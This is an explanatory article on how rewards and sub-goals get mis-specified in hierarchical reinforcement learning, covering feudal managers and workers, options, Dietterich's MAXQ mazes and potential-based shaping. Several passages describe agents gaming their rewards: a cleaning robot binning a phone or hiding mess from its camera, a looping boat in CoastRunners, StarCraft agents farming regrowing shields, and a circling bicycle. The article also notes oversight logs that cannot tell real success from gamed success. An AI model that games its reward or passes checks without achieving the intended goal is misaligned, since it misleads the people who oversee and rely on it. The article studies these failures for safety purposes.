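# Reward and sub-goal mis-specification in hierarchical reinforcement learning

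## How a hierarchical agent works and where its goals can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. An upper level, the manager, picks an intermediate target, called a sub-goal, and a lower level, the worker, takes the detailed actions to reach it. Engineers use this arrangement for tasks that are too long to learn one small action at a time.

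A hierarchy also increases the number of goals that someone has to specify. Besides a reward for the whole task, the system usually needs a test of whether the worker has reached each sub-goal. A reward or sub-goal is mis-specified when pursuing it leads away from the intended objective. Training the worker better does not fix a mis-specified sub-goal, because a more skilful worker reaches the wrong target more reliably.

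### States, rewards and policies

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, this might be its position, camera image and battery charge) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule that assigns each state either a single action or a probability for every action.

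The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, r₂ the one after that, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that follows the tenth action adds about 0.39 to the return. The same reward after the hundredth action adds about 0.00003. So the choice of γ matters as well as the choice of reward: a low value favours whatever pays soon.

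Many algorithms estimate value, the return an agent can expect from a given state. Q-learning, used in much of the early work on hierarchies, keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In this basic form, each update passes information about a distant reward back by only one step.

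### Why long tasks get levels

Long tasks are difficult mainly because information about rewards is slow to travel back to early decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so that a 30-second mission contains 1,000 decisions. A flat agent, which has a single policy and no separate levels, has to work out which of those decisions led to the reward at the end. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, attributed the slowness to the length of the path from start to goal, since information about future rewards must pass back along all of it. A manager that chose a new sub-goal every hundred steps would make ten decisions in the same flight.

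Hierarchy has other benefits besides shorter chains of decisions. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), also lists the reuse of skills across tasks and better exploration, because the agent commits to a coherent course of action where a flat agent might act at random. The overview describes drawbacks too. A fixed set of skills may exclude the best possible policy, which single actions can always express. For example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors learns faster than one without, until it meets a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. A hierarchy that fits the problem badly can slow learning down, and finding a good one may take more data and computation than solving the task without one. The benefits therefore depend on whether the skills suit the task, and in much of the older work a programmer chose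 them.

### Options

One of the two main designs comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) Their building block, the option, is a reusable behaviour with three parts:

- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
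- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

"Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs" gives the example of an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. Its initiation set contains only states with a door present, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a manager can choose among single actions and long behaviours in the same way. The manager treats the whole run of an option as one decision and credits that decision with the discounted rewards collected during the run.

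Nothing in this definition requires the option to have a reward of its own. A programmer may write its policy by hand. But if the option is to improve with practice, it needs something to improve towards, and for this Sutton and colleagues introduced sub-goal values. Each state in which the option may end receives a number g, which expresses how desirable it is to end there. If the option runs for k steps, it learns to maximise

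r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏg(exit state)

where the exit state is the state in which the option stops and control returns to the manager. They tried this in a grid of rooms joined by hallways. Each option had one target hallway, worth 1, while the other hallway and everything else outside the room were worth 0. All other rewards were zero. Even under random movement, the agent's estimates came reliably close to the correct values.

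The experiment shows that an option can learn to reach a sub-goal, but it does not test whether the sub-goal is worth reaching. The paper explicitly takes the sub-goals as given and leaves their source for others to study.

### Managers, workers and reward hiding

The other main design is older. In 1993 Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, described a chain of command modelled on a feudal estate, in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and hands out reward and punishment as it sees fit. Only the lowest level acts on the world. (Words such as "order" and "obey" are metaphors for signals between parts of a program.)

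The system follows two principles, information hiding and reward hiding. Under information hiding, each level sees only what it needs, so a worker does not know what task its manager has received from above, and the manager does not follow the worker's detailed choices. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker only for reaching the sub-goal it set. The worker is rewarded even if the manager's own goal fails, and gets nothing if it misses the sub-goal but happens to achieve what the manager wanted.

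Reward hiding makes learning much easier. Early in training, the manager's orders are close to guesses, and the agent may never have reached the overall goal. If the worker's reward depended on overall success, the worker would receive almost no reward, and the little it received would reflect the quality of orders it didn't choose. With reward hiding, the worker can get better at going south while the manager is still learning whether south is the right way to go. In the paper's words, the worker learns to achieve sub-goals "even when the manager was mistaken in setting these sub-goals."

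Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal within the present one. At first the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many actions on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong place. Later it reached the goal in far fewer steps. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was again slow at first, because it kept searching the old location, but it then explored efficiently because its workers had already learned to navigate the maze. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either system and asked readers to interpret the results with care.

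A worker that goes south on command, wherever the goal lies, can be reused when the goal moves, but it will also go south when the goal lies north. Information hiding keeps the worker from seeing the larger task, so it cannot notice the mistake. Dayan and Hinton conceded that a worker that knew the task above its manager's could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. Taking that idea to its limit, however, would give every worker a problem as large as the whole task and remove the reason for having a hierarchy.

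Their system did have one safeguard. A manager updated its estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered, so that it would not credit a bad order for a lucky accident. This requires an exact test of whether the order was carried out. Such a test is easy in a grid, where the agent either has or hasn't entered the southern region, but few orders outside a grid are so easy to check. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) uses an exact test for the feudal worker's reward, which is 1 when the state equals the sub-goal and 0 otherwise.

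### One cycle of a cleaning robot

To illustrate how rewards fail, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose that this robot has a manager and a worker. Its designer gives the manager 10 points for every room that passes an inspection in the morning, and takes away 50 for every possession that a member of staff reports lost. One cycle might then run like this:

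1. The manager reads a coarse summary of the state: meeting room, cluttered floor, battery nearly full. From a fixed menu of sub-goals it chooses "clear the floor".
2. The worker receives that sub-goal along with its own detailed view of the room. It drives, grips, lifts and releases, several times a second, while the manager waits.
3. After every action, software checks the image from a ceiling camera. If no object is visible on the floor, the worker receives a reward of 1 and stops. If ten minutes pass first, it stops with nothing.
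4. Control returns to the manager in the exit state. The manager adds up the task reward that results and revises its estimate of how well "clear the floor" works in a cluttered meeting room.
5. The worker adjusts its policy on the strength of its own reward, and the manager picks the next sub-goal, probably "vacuum".

The problem is in step 3, because the camera test gives the same reward of 1 to several different exit states. The worker might put the wrappers in the bin and a stray phone on the table. It might also put everything in the bin, including the phone, or push everything behind a sofa where the camera cannot see it.

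Discounting then breaks the tie in favor of the wrong option. If sorting the objects takes 200 actions, binning them all takes 40, and γ is 0.99, then at the start the reward for sorting is worth about 0.14 and the reward for binning about 0.68. A well-trained worker therefore bins everything, including the phone. This maximizes the worker's own reward, but the manager loses 50 points when the owner complains.

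### Three objectives and two gaps

The example contains three objectives, which are easy to run together because all of them concern a clean office.

| Objective | Where it is found | In the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | In the designer's mind, perhaps in no formula at all | An office that staff can use in the morning, with the rubbish gone and their belongings safe |
| Task reward | In the training of the manager | 10 points for a room that passes inspection, minus 50 for a reported loss |
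| Worker reward | In the training of the worker | 1 when the camera shows nothing on the floor |

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes the reward that an agent maximises from a fitness function, which scores the finished policy by what people wanted from it. A designer can measure a policy's fitness by running it, but has no formula for fitness to give the learning algorithm, and so must search for a reward that leads the agent to a policy with high fitness. The paper adds that in a feudal hierarchy, the manager receives the task reward and the worker receives a separate "pseudo-reward" for progress towards its sub-goal. Pseudo-reward is an older name for the worker reward.

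The difference between the intended objective and the task reward can be called the design gap. Any agent that learns from a reward can have it, with or without a hierarchy. Only a hierarchical agent can also have a delegation gap, which is the difference between the task reward and the worker reward. The size of this second gap depends on the architecture. Some option systems train both levels on the task reward, so there is no separate worker reward to mis-specify, whereas feudal systems separate the two rewards by design.

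The binned phone is an example of the delegation gap, because the task reward penalised the loss and the worker reward ignored it. If the designer had forgotten the 50-point penalty, the phone would still end up in the bin, but manager and worker would both score well, and comparing their rewards could not reveal a problem. Fixing the original version means changing the worker's test or the menu of sub-goals, whereas fixing the altered version means changing the manager's objective.

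Training the manager gives some protection against bad worker rewards but none against the design gap, because the manager is trained only on the task reward. A manager that loses 50 points often enough after ordering "clear the floor" will lower its estimate of that order's value and may learn to order something else first, such as "put belongings on the table". This works only if the menu contains a better order and the penalty arrives soon enough, and clearly enough, for the manager to connect it with the right decision.

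### Where an error can enter

The manager's reward is the most familiar place for a goal to go wrong. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and so rewards a cleaning robot for using it. The robot may pour the bleach down the drain. This is reward hacking, which means gaining more of a stated reward in a way that lowers or bypasses the intended objective. In a hierarchy, the manager would order the pouring and a competent worker would carry it out.

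The manager can also choose the wrong sub-goal even when its reward is sound. It may be early in its training and still guessing, or the designer may have left out the sub-goal that the situation calls for. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, for example, the trained system moved north from one square beside the barrier although south was better, because of how the designers had divided the space, and more training of the worker would not correct this.

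The test for whether a sub-goal has been met can also be wrong. The sub-goal may be sensible, such as "clear the floor", while the test checks something else, such as what the ceiling camera can see. Amodei and colleagues describe a non-hierarchical example, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. They also argue that the chance of an exploitable flaw rises steeply with a system's complexity. A hierarchy with twenty sub-goals may have twenty tests, each of which the agent might pass without achieving the sub-goal.

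The stopping rule is the easiest part for designers to overlook because it looks like a technical detail. It determines when the worker stops and the state in which the manager takes over. A worker given an impossible sub-goal will pursue it forever unless a time limit stops it, which is why Dayan and Hinton needed a time-out. A stopping rule may also fail to distinguish success from failure. Sutton and colleagues describe a docking behaviour that stops either when the robot reaches its charger or when it leaves the area where the behaviour applies. A manager that cannot tell these outcomes apart will plan badly.

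When a subtask can end successfully in several ways, Dietterich remarked, the programmer has to guess how good each ending is. A wrong guess can make the whole policy worse than it need be even when every subtask is optimal by its own reward, a condition he called recursive optimality. Learning the stopping rule from data can instead produce degenerate options. For example, an option that always stopped after one step would leave the manager making every small decision. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every option a fixed length, partly to avoid such solutions.

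Of these four places, only the manager's reward belongs to the design gap. Errors in the other three open or widen the delegation gap.

### Hierarchy as an aid to oversight

Amodei and colleagues, however, proposed hierarchy as a safety measure. They discussed it as part of scalable oversight, the problem of training an agent on an objective that is impractical to check often. For an agent that cleans an office, the objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Checking the agent's work thousands of times during training requires a simpler question, such as "is there any visible dirt on the floor?"

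A hierarchy would ease the problem because only the top-level agent would need careful evaluation. It takes few actions, each abstract and long-lasting, so it might learn even if those evaluations are rare. Its subagents need frequent feedback, which they get as "synthetic" rewards from the level above for completing each action correctly. Amodei and colleagues called this approach particularly promising. Klissarov and colleagues add that a person can follow and correct steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which is hardly possible with a list of forces at a robot's joints.

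In a footnote to the proposal, Amodei and colleagues warn that subagents in hierarchical reinforcement learning may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as a human may worry that the top-level agent doesn't serve the human's goals. They call the analogy intriguing and suggest that work on hierarchies and work on safety might inform each other.

The footnote limits the proposal more than its position suggests. Careful evaluation of the manager bears directly on the design gap, but the human evaluator does not look at the synthetic rewards below it. Those rewards are still quick tests run thousands of times, which careful human judgement was supposed to replace. Legibility has the same limit, because the log entry "clear the floor: done" is identical whether the phone is on the table or in the bin. The argument for oversight therefore holds to the extent that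 completing a sub-goal, as the system measures it, actually advances the task. Amodei and colleagues did not test that condition, and the experiments they suggested in the same chapter concern agents that see their reward only occasionally, with no hierarchy involved.

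## A two-room maze: a sub-goal that ignores what comes next

Completing a sub-goal can fail to advance the task even in a small maze. Dietterich's example has two rooms side by side, joined by two doors. A robot starts somewhere in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east, its moves never fail, and each move gives a reward of -1. The goal is 2 moves from the square just beyond the upper door and 6 moves from the square just beyond the lower door.

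The maze illustrates MAXQ, Dietterich's method for learning with a programmer-designed hierarchy. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends and assigns a pseudo-reward to each state in which it can end. The worker learns to maximise the ordinary task reward it collects on the way plus the pseudo-reward at the end. In the maze, the manager first calls "Exit", which ends when the robot leaves the left room, and then "GotoGoal", which ends when the robot reaches the goal.

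Dietterich set the pseudo-reward for Exit to 0 at both doors, since either one achieves the sub-goal of leaving the room. Only the walk to the door then affects the worker's score, so the worker learns to take whichever door is nearer.

### The cost of the nearer door

Dietterich's text gives no distances for individual squares in the left room, so suppose the robot starts 2 moves from the lower exit and 3 from the upper one.

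| | Lower door | Upper door |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the exit state | 2 | 3 |
| Worker's score for Exit | −2 | −3 |
| Moves from there to the goal | 6 | 2 |
| Moves in all | 8 | 5 |

The worker's score is better at the lower door, so the robot leaves that way and takes 8 moves where 5 would have been enough. (The distances are only an illustration. On a square grid, the routes from one square to the goal are either all even or all odd in length, so in Dietterich's maze a wrong door costs 2 extra moves or 4.)

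The designer wants a short journey, and a penalty of 1 per move expresses exactly that, so there is no design gap here. The whole loss comes from the delegation gap. The worker's reward also counts every move correctly, and its only error is the amount given at the door.

*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016) explains that MAXQ learns two value estimates for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and determines the worker's policy. The level above receives the other, which excludes the pseudo-reward, as its reward for calling the subtask. So despite the error, the manager correctly learns that calling Exit from this square leads to a total of −8, but it has no other subtask to call in the left room.

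### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

Dietterich used the maze to distinguish two standards for a hierarchical policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies the hierarchy can express. A recursively optimal policy only requires each subtask's policy to be the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Neither standard guarantees the best policy overall, because the hierarchy may rule that policy out.

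The robot's behaviour in the maze meets the second standard. GotoGoal follows the shortest path to the goal, Exit follows the shortest path out of the room, and the manager calls them in the only order that works. No level could raise its own score by changing its policy. But the same hierarchy allows a policy in which Exit always uses the upper door, and that policy reaches the goal sooner from some squares, so the robot's behaviour is not hierarchically optimal.

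The better policy is not recursively optimal. To get the best result for the robot overall, a worker that starts nearer the lower door has to walk to the upper one, even though this lowers its score on its own reward.

According to Dietterich, nobody had noticed the problem before, because earlier work gave each subtask only one end state, so the worker could not end in a wrong one.

### Why designers accept the weaker standard

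Suppose the goal moves to the bottom of the right room. The best exit is now the lower door, so a worker that had learned to prefer the upper one would need retraining. The policy of taking the nearer door is not the best for either position of the goal, but the manager can use it for both without retraining the worker, and the worker doesn't need to observe where the goal is. Dietterich called such subtasks context-free.

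He measured how much this saves in a different problem, where a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and takes them to another. Ordinary Q-learning has to store 3,000 values. A MAXQ hierarchy needs 14,000 if every subtask observes the full state, but only 632 if each subtask ignores the parts of the state that are irrelevant to it. For example, the subtask of driving to a given place can ignore whether the passenger is on board.

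Learning speed followed the same pattern in a version of the taxi problem with unreliable steering. The hierarchy with full states took longer to converge than Q-learning. The hierarchy with reduced states reached the level of the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as Q-learning needed. In these trials, the hierarchy learned faster than Q-learning only when its workers ignored their context, which is also why the robot goes through the wrong door.

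A rival method, Parr and Russell's Hierarchy of Abstract Machines, does find the hierarchically optimal policy. It must use information about the right room when choosing a door, so the part of the program that leaves the left room has to depend on the goal. In general, that part has to depend on the whole state, and its solution no longer transfers to other contexts. Dietterich concluded that designers should start with context-free subtasks and relax them where necessary, although he conceded that recursively optimal policies "may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones".

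Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) made the same choice in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*. They compared several hierarchical methods for driving a taxi in a three-dimensional racing simulator and settled on MAXQ, knowing that a recursively optimal policy takes the closest exit whatever the destination. They regarded both kinds of optimality as valuable, since subtasks that depend only on local conditions generalise more easily. *Algorithms for Batch Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explicitly targets recursive optimality. Its algorithm learns from stored records of single actions and provably reaches that target for any valid hierarchy if the records cover enough states and actions. A designer can therefore try several hierarchies on the same data.

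### How much one call can lose

An elementary argument, which is not in Dietterich's paper, limits the damage from wrong payments at the exits. Let d(x) be the cost of reaching exit x, V(x) the true value of carrying on from there, and p(x) the payment that the worker receives for stopping there. The worker chooses the exit w with the highest p(x) − d(x). The best exit for the task, b, is the one with the highest V(x) − d(x). The loss from the worker's choice is

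L = [V(b) − d(b)] − [V(w) − d(w)]

Adding and subtracting the payments splits this into two parts:

L = {[p(b) − d(b)] − [p(w) − d(w)]} + {[V(b) − p(b)] − [V(w) − p(w)]}

The first part cannot be positive, because w is the exit with the highest score for the worker. That leaves only the second part, which compares the errors in the payments at two exits:

L ≤ max(V − p) − min(V − p)

In the maze, p is 0 at both doors, so V − p is −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower, and the bound is 4. The loss in the example was 3. It reaches 4 if the two doors are equally far away and the worker chooses the lower one.

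The bound depends on how much the errors differ between exits, not on their size. Exit rewards of 0 and −4 would work as well as the true values of −2 and −6, so the programmer needs to know only that the upper door is better by 4. With a single exit, the errors cannot differ, so the bound is zero. This fits Dietterich's explanation of why earlier work had not run into the problem.

The argument assumes that the worker has fully learned its subtask, that it always reaches some exit, that V correctly gives the return from that exit onward, and that later rewards are not discounted. It also covers only one call, and a task with many calls can lose some return on each.

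### A stopping rule that keeps the robot in a loop

Dietterich's second example breaks one of those assumptions. He gave the robot a fourth action, a move west, and considered a stopping rule for the right room modelled on the one for the left. Under this rule, the subtask ends and counts as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. He called this a very natural definition.

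Under that rule, the right-hand worker heads for the nearest of the goal, the upper door and the lower door. A robot that has just entered by the upper door is 2 moves from the goal but only 1 move from the left room, so it goes back. The manager then calls Exit, which brings the robot through the door again. Dietterich notes that from all but a few squares near the goal, every policy the manager can build loops this way forever.

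Both workers complete their subtasks by the shortest route on every lap and receive their full subtask reward. But the task reward falls by at least 2 per lap, indefinitely. The one-call bound no longer applies because V(x) was the value of finishing the task from exit x, and the robot never finishes from these exits. The smallest value of V − p is minus infinity, so the formula puts no limit on the loss.

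The correction is a one-line change that counts the right-hand subtask as successful only if the robot reaches the goal. Such mistakes are harder to find when nobody can see the whole maze at once, and Dietterich reports that he found them easy to make.

He came across another when he rebuilt a larger maze of Parr's, a network of hallways and intersections. One subtask was to leave a hallway at an intersection. Unless the subtask was defined as reaching a different intersection from the one where the robot had started, the algorithm would always learn to take one step backwards, since that was by far the easiest way to finish. Parr's own method does not have this weakness, because it evaluates each choice by its effect on the whole journey, and stepping back to the start doesn't help with that.

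### Correcting what the exits pay

The most direct fix is to set the worker's reward for each exit to that exit's true value. With rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, the worker in the example compares totals of −5 and −8 and takes the upper door. The recursively optimal policy is then also hierarchically optimal, and in this maze it is the best of all policies.

To set those payments, however, the programmer has to know how well the rest of the task can go from every exit, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn. The payments also tie the worker to one position of the goal. If the goal moves to the bottom of the right room, they send the robot to the wrong door, so this repair gives up the reuse that made recursive optimality attractive. (Potential-based shaping, a related way of paying for intermediate states, leaves the best policy unchanged.)

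Dean and Lin had proposed in 1995 that the algorithm should find the exit values itself. Their method starts from guesses, solves every subtask, computes the value of each exit, and repeats the process with the new values. In the maze, guesses of 0 and 0 would first produce a worker that takes the nearer door. Solving the right room then gives values of −2 and −6, and the second round produces a worker that takes the better door. (Dietterich's paper is inconsistent about whether the method converges in general to the hierarchically optimal policy or the recursively optimal one.) The whole hierarchy must be solved again in every round, which is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

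Dietterich suggested a less demanding variant, in which the algorithm adjusts the reward for an exit each time a worker stops there. This works fully only if the worker observes everything that affects the exit's value. Otherwise the reward settles at an average. If the goal were at the top of the right room half the time and at the mirror-image position at the bottom the other half, the reward for each door would average −4, and the worker would go back to taking the nearer door.

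In his own experiments he used a simpler method, sorting each subtask's end states into good and bad and giving a reward of 0 for the good ones and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for the bad ones. He found that this worked very well on the problems he tried. In the maze, the programmer would mark the lower door as bad. The worker would then compare −3 for the upper door with −102 for the lower one and take the upper door.

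A penalty of that size can also make the robot avoid the lower door when it is the better exit. Suppose the upper door were 50 moves away and the lower door still 2. The robot would walk to the upper door and need 52 moves in all, although the route through the lower door takes 8. The one-call bound also rises, because V − p is now −2 at the upper door and 94 at the lower, a difference of 96, compared with 4 when p was 0 at both doors. A fixed penalty is therefore safe where a bad exit is a failure, as in the looping maze, and riskier where one exit is only somewhat worse than another.

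### Giving the manager an alternative

All these repairs change the worker's reward. The manager's reward was correct from the start, but a correct reward helps the manager avoid a bad subtask only if a better one is available. In the left room, Exit is the only subtask available, so the manager must choose it whether it leads to −8, to −80 or to an endless loop.

To give the manager more options, Dietterich suggested defining a few subtasks that are identical except for their pseudo-rewards. The maze would need two, one for each door. The manager would then compare −8 with −5 and call the subtask for the upper door. If the goal moved, it could call the one for the lower door instead, without retraining the workers. However, each variant needs its own training and gives the manager another choice to evaluate.

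Parr devised a way to generate enough variants to approximate the hierarchically optimal policy as closely as desired, for hierarchies where nobody can list the useful ones by hand. Dietterich judged it quite inefficient because it solves a long series of optimisation problems for each subtask. Jonsson and Gómez describe a special class of problems in which variants take far less work to produce. Once an algorithm has solved the component tasks in this class, it can combine their solutions into a new solution without further learning, which is useful for subtasks with several end states.

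Single actions could also be added to the manager's menu. From the square in the example, one step north leaves the robot 3 moves from the lower exit and 2 from the upper. If the manager takes that step itself and then calls Exit, the worker goes to the upper exit, and the journey takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 moves. The worker still goes to the nearest exit regardless of what comes next, but the manager has learned to call Exit from a square where the nearest exit is the better one.

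*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013, first circulated in 1998) analysed both kinds of menu. A macro-action is an option confined to one region, such as a room, that runs until the agent leaves it. If the manager can use only macro-actions, it makes decisions only at the borders between regions, so the planning problem is much smaller. The quality of the result then depends on which macro-actions the manager has, whereas adding all the single-step actions guarantees that the best policy is still available.

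That guarantee makes planning slower, because the manager again has to consider every square and has more choices in each. Hauskrecht had also shown that if the initial estimates of value are too high everywhere, a standard planning method needs at least as many rounds with the extra macro-actions as without them. Hauskrecht and colleagues justify the effort of producing macro-actions mainly by reusing them across a series of related tasks.

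### Interrupting a worker early

The repairs so far leave a worker in control until its subtask ends. Sutton and colleagues proposed letting the manager reconsider while an option is still running. The rule, as given in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, is to compare the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again at each step, and to switch if continuing is worth less. The resulting policy is provably at least as good as the original from every state. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues had in mind engineers who already have a set of controllers for a robot, perhaps written by hand, and need to decide when to switch between them.

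In the left room, interruption by itself doesn't change the robot's route. The manager can stop Exit after a single step, but it can then only call Exit again, so the robot continues to the lower door.

Interruption helps when the manager has several subtasks and the situation changes while one of them is running. Dietterich tested this by having the taxi's passenger change destination, with probability 0.3, just after the taxi had set off with the passenger on board. A worker that has to finish driving to the old destination responds late, so even the best hierarchical policy falls short of the best policy overall. When Dietterich let the manager choose again after every move, the taxi reached optimal performance.

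The gain was smaller in a 10-by-10 grid designed by Kaelbling, in which the agent finds its way between landmarks. For one pair of start and goal, the route through the landmarks takes 18 moves and the direct route takes 10. An agent that can drop a landmark as soon as a better one is available rarely has to visit any. Choosing again at every move shortened the journey by about one move on average, and ordinary Q-learning shortened it by about one more.

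The method needs more information than a plain hierarchy because a manager that can intervene at any moment needs good estimates in every state, not only in the exit states where a plain hierarchy's manager takes over. Interrupting subtasks too early in training also keeps the manager from learning where each one leads, because they don't run to completion. In the taxi task, Dietterich at first let each subtask run for 500 actions without interruption, then reduced the limit by 10 after every trial until it reached 1. Performance dropped for a while as the limit shrank, then recovered.

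A manager can also be trained for one way of running the hierarchy and then used in the other. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects in a small grid where each step costs 1. They computed the return for all four combinations:

| | Run: subtasks always finish | Run: manager chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for subtasks that always finish | −12 | −11 |
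| Trained for a choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the manager interrupt subtasks after ordinary training saves one step, and training it for interruption saves three more. But a manager trained for interruption does worse than the original if it must let every subtask finish.

Liu and Jing show that choosing afresh at every step does no harm in two-level hierarchies, provided that the manager's policy was optimal for the way it was trained. In deeper hierarchies, this guarantee also requires every lower task to choose only among subtasks that the top task could call directly. Otherwise, a new decision at the top passes through intermediate workers that choose by their own rewards, which may differ from the reward of the task above. Liu and Jing construct a case in which choosing afresh then lowers the value of the task it was supposed to improve.

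## Sub-goal bonuses in agents without a hierarchy: the circling bicycle and NetHack

A flat agent has no workers to misdirect, but it can end up in the same sort of loop as Dietterich's robot if its designer rewards it for intermediate steps. Designers add these bonuses, called shaping rewards, to the task reward to guide the agent while the task reward itself is still too far away to learn from. A flat agent learns from the combined reward, so a badly chosen bonus widens the design gap.

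### A bicycle that drove in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent had to learn to balance while also learning to reach a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never get that far by accident, so they also rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

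In their first experiments, the researchers did not subtract any reward when the bicycle drove away from the goal. It circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' explanation that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

Suppose the agent had earned 1 point for every metre it moved closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, each lap would bring the bicycle 100 metres closer to the goal and then take it 100 metres away again, earning 100 points. Ten laps would earn 1,000 points, as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the bicycle could keep circling to earn more. The agent would have learned to balance, steer and collect reward, but it would have made no progress towards the goal.

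### When a loop is worth more than the goal

Discounting stops a loop from paying an infinite amount, but the loop can still win. Take γ = 0.95 and a prize of 10 that follows the tenth action. At the start, the prize is worth 10 × 0.95⁹, or about 6.3. Now suppose the agent can step back and forth between two states and collect a bonus of 1 after every second action. For ever, that is worth

0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.7

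so the agent does better by never fetching the prize.

A smaller bonus helps only if the prize is close enough. With a bonus of 0.6, the loop is worth about 5.8 and the agent goes for the prize. But if the prize follows the twentieth action, it is worth only 3.8 at the start, and the agent chooses the loop instead. To choose a safe bonus, the designer would have to know how far the goal is from every state where the agent might find a loop.

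*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a catalogue of 26 surprising results from machine learning, describes two such loops in computer games. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, Amodei and colleagues used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and hitting other boats, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

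In the other case, from the strategy game StarCraft II, Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that regrow. The agents let these shields recover and then damaged them again instead of killing the units.

### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

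F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a better state therefore earns a bonus, and a move back has to be paid for.

Klassen illustrates this with a small bicycle problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move, a forward move yields 2 and a backward move still yields −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it moves forward and back, so it can keep accumulating reward without reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still yields 2 but a backward move yields −4. The round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

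The same cancellation happens on any route. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n moves only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps moving. The total then approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In the two-state loop above, potentials of 0 and 1 would give the agent a bonus of 0.95 for stepping forward and a penalty of 1 for stepping back. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.95 and cancels the bonus. The loop is therefore worth nothing, while the prize is still worth 6.3.

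The proof for whole policies uses the same subtraction. For any action in state s, the best return with the bonus equals the best return without it, minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the bonus cannot change which action is best. The identity also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

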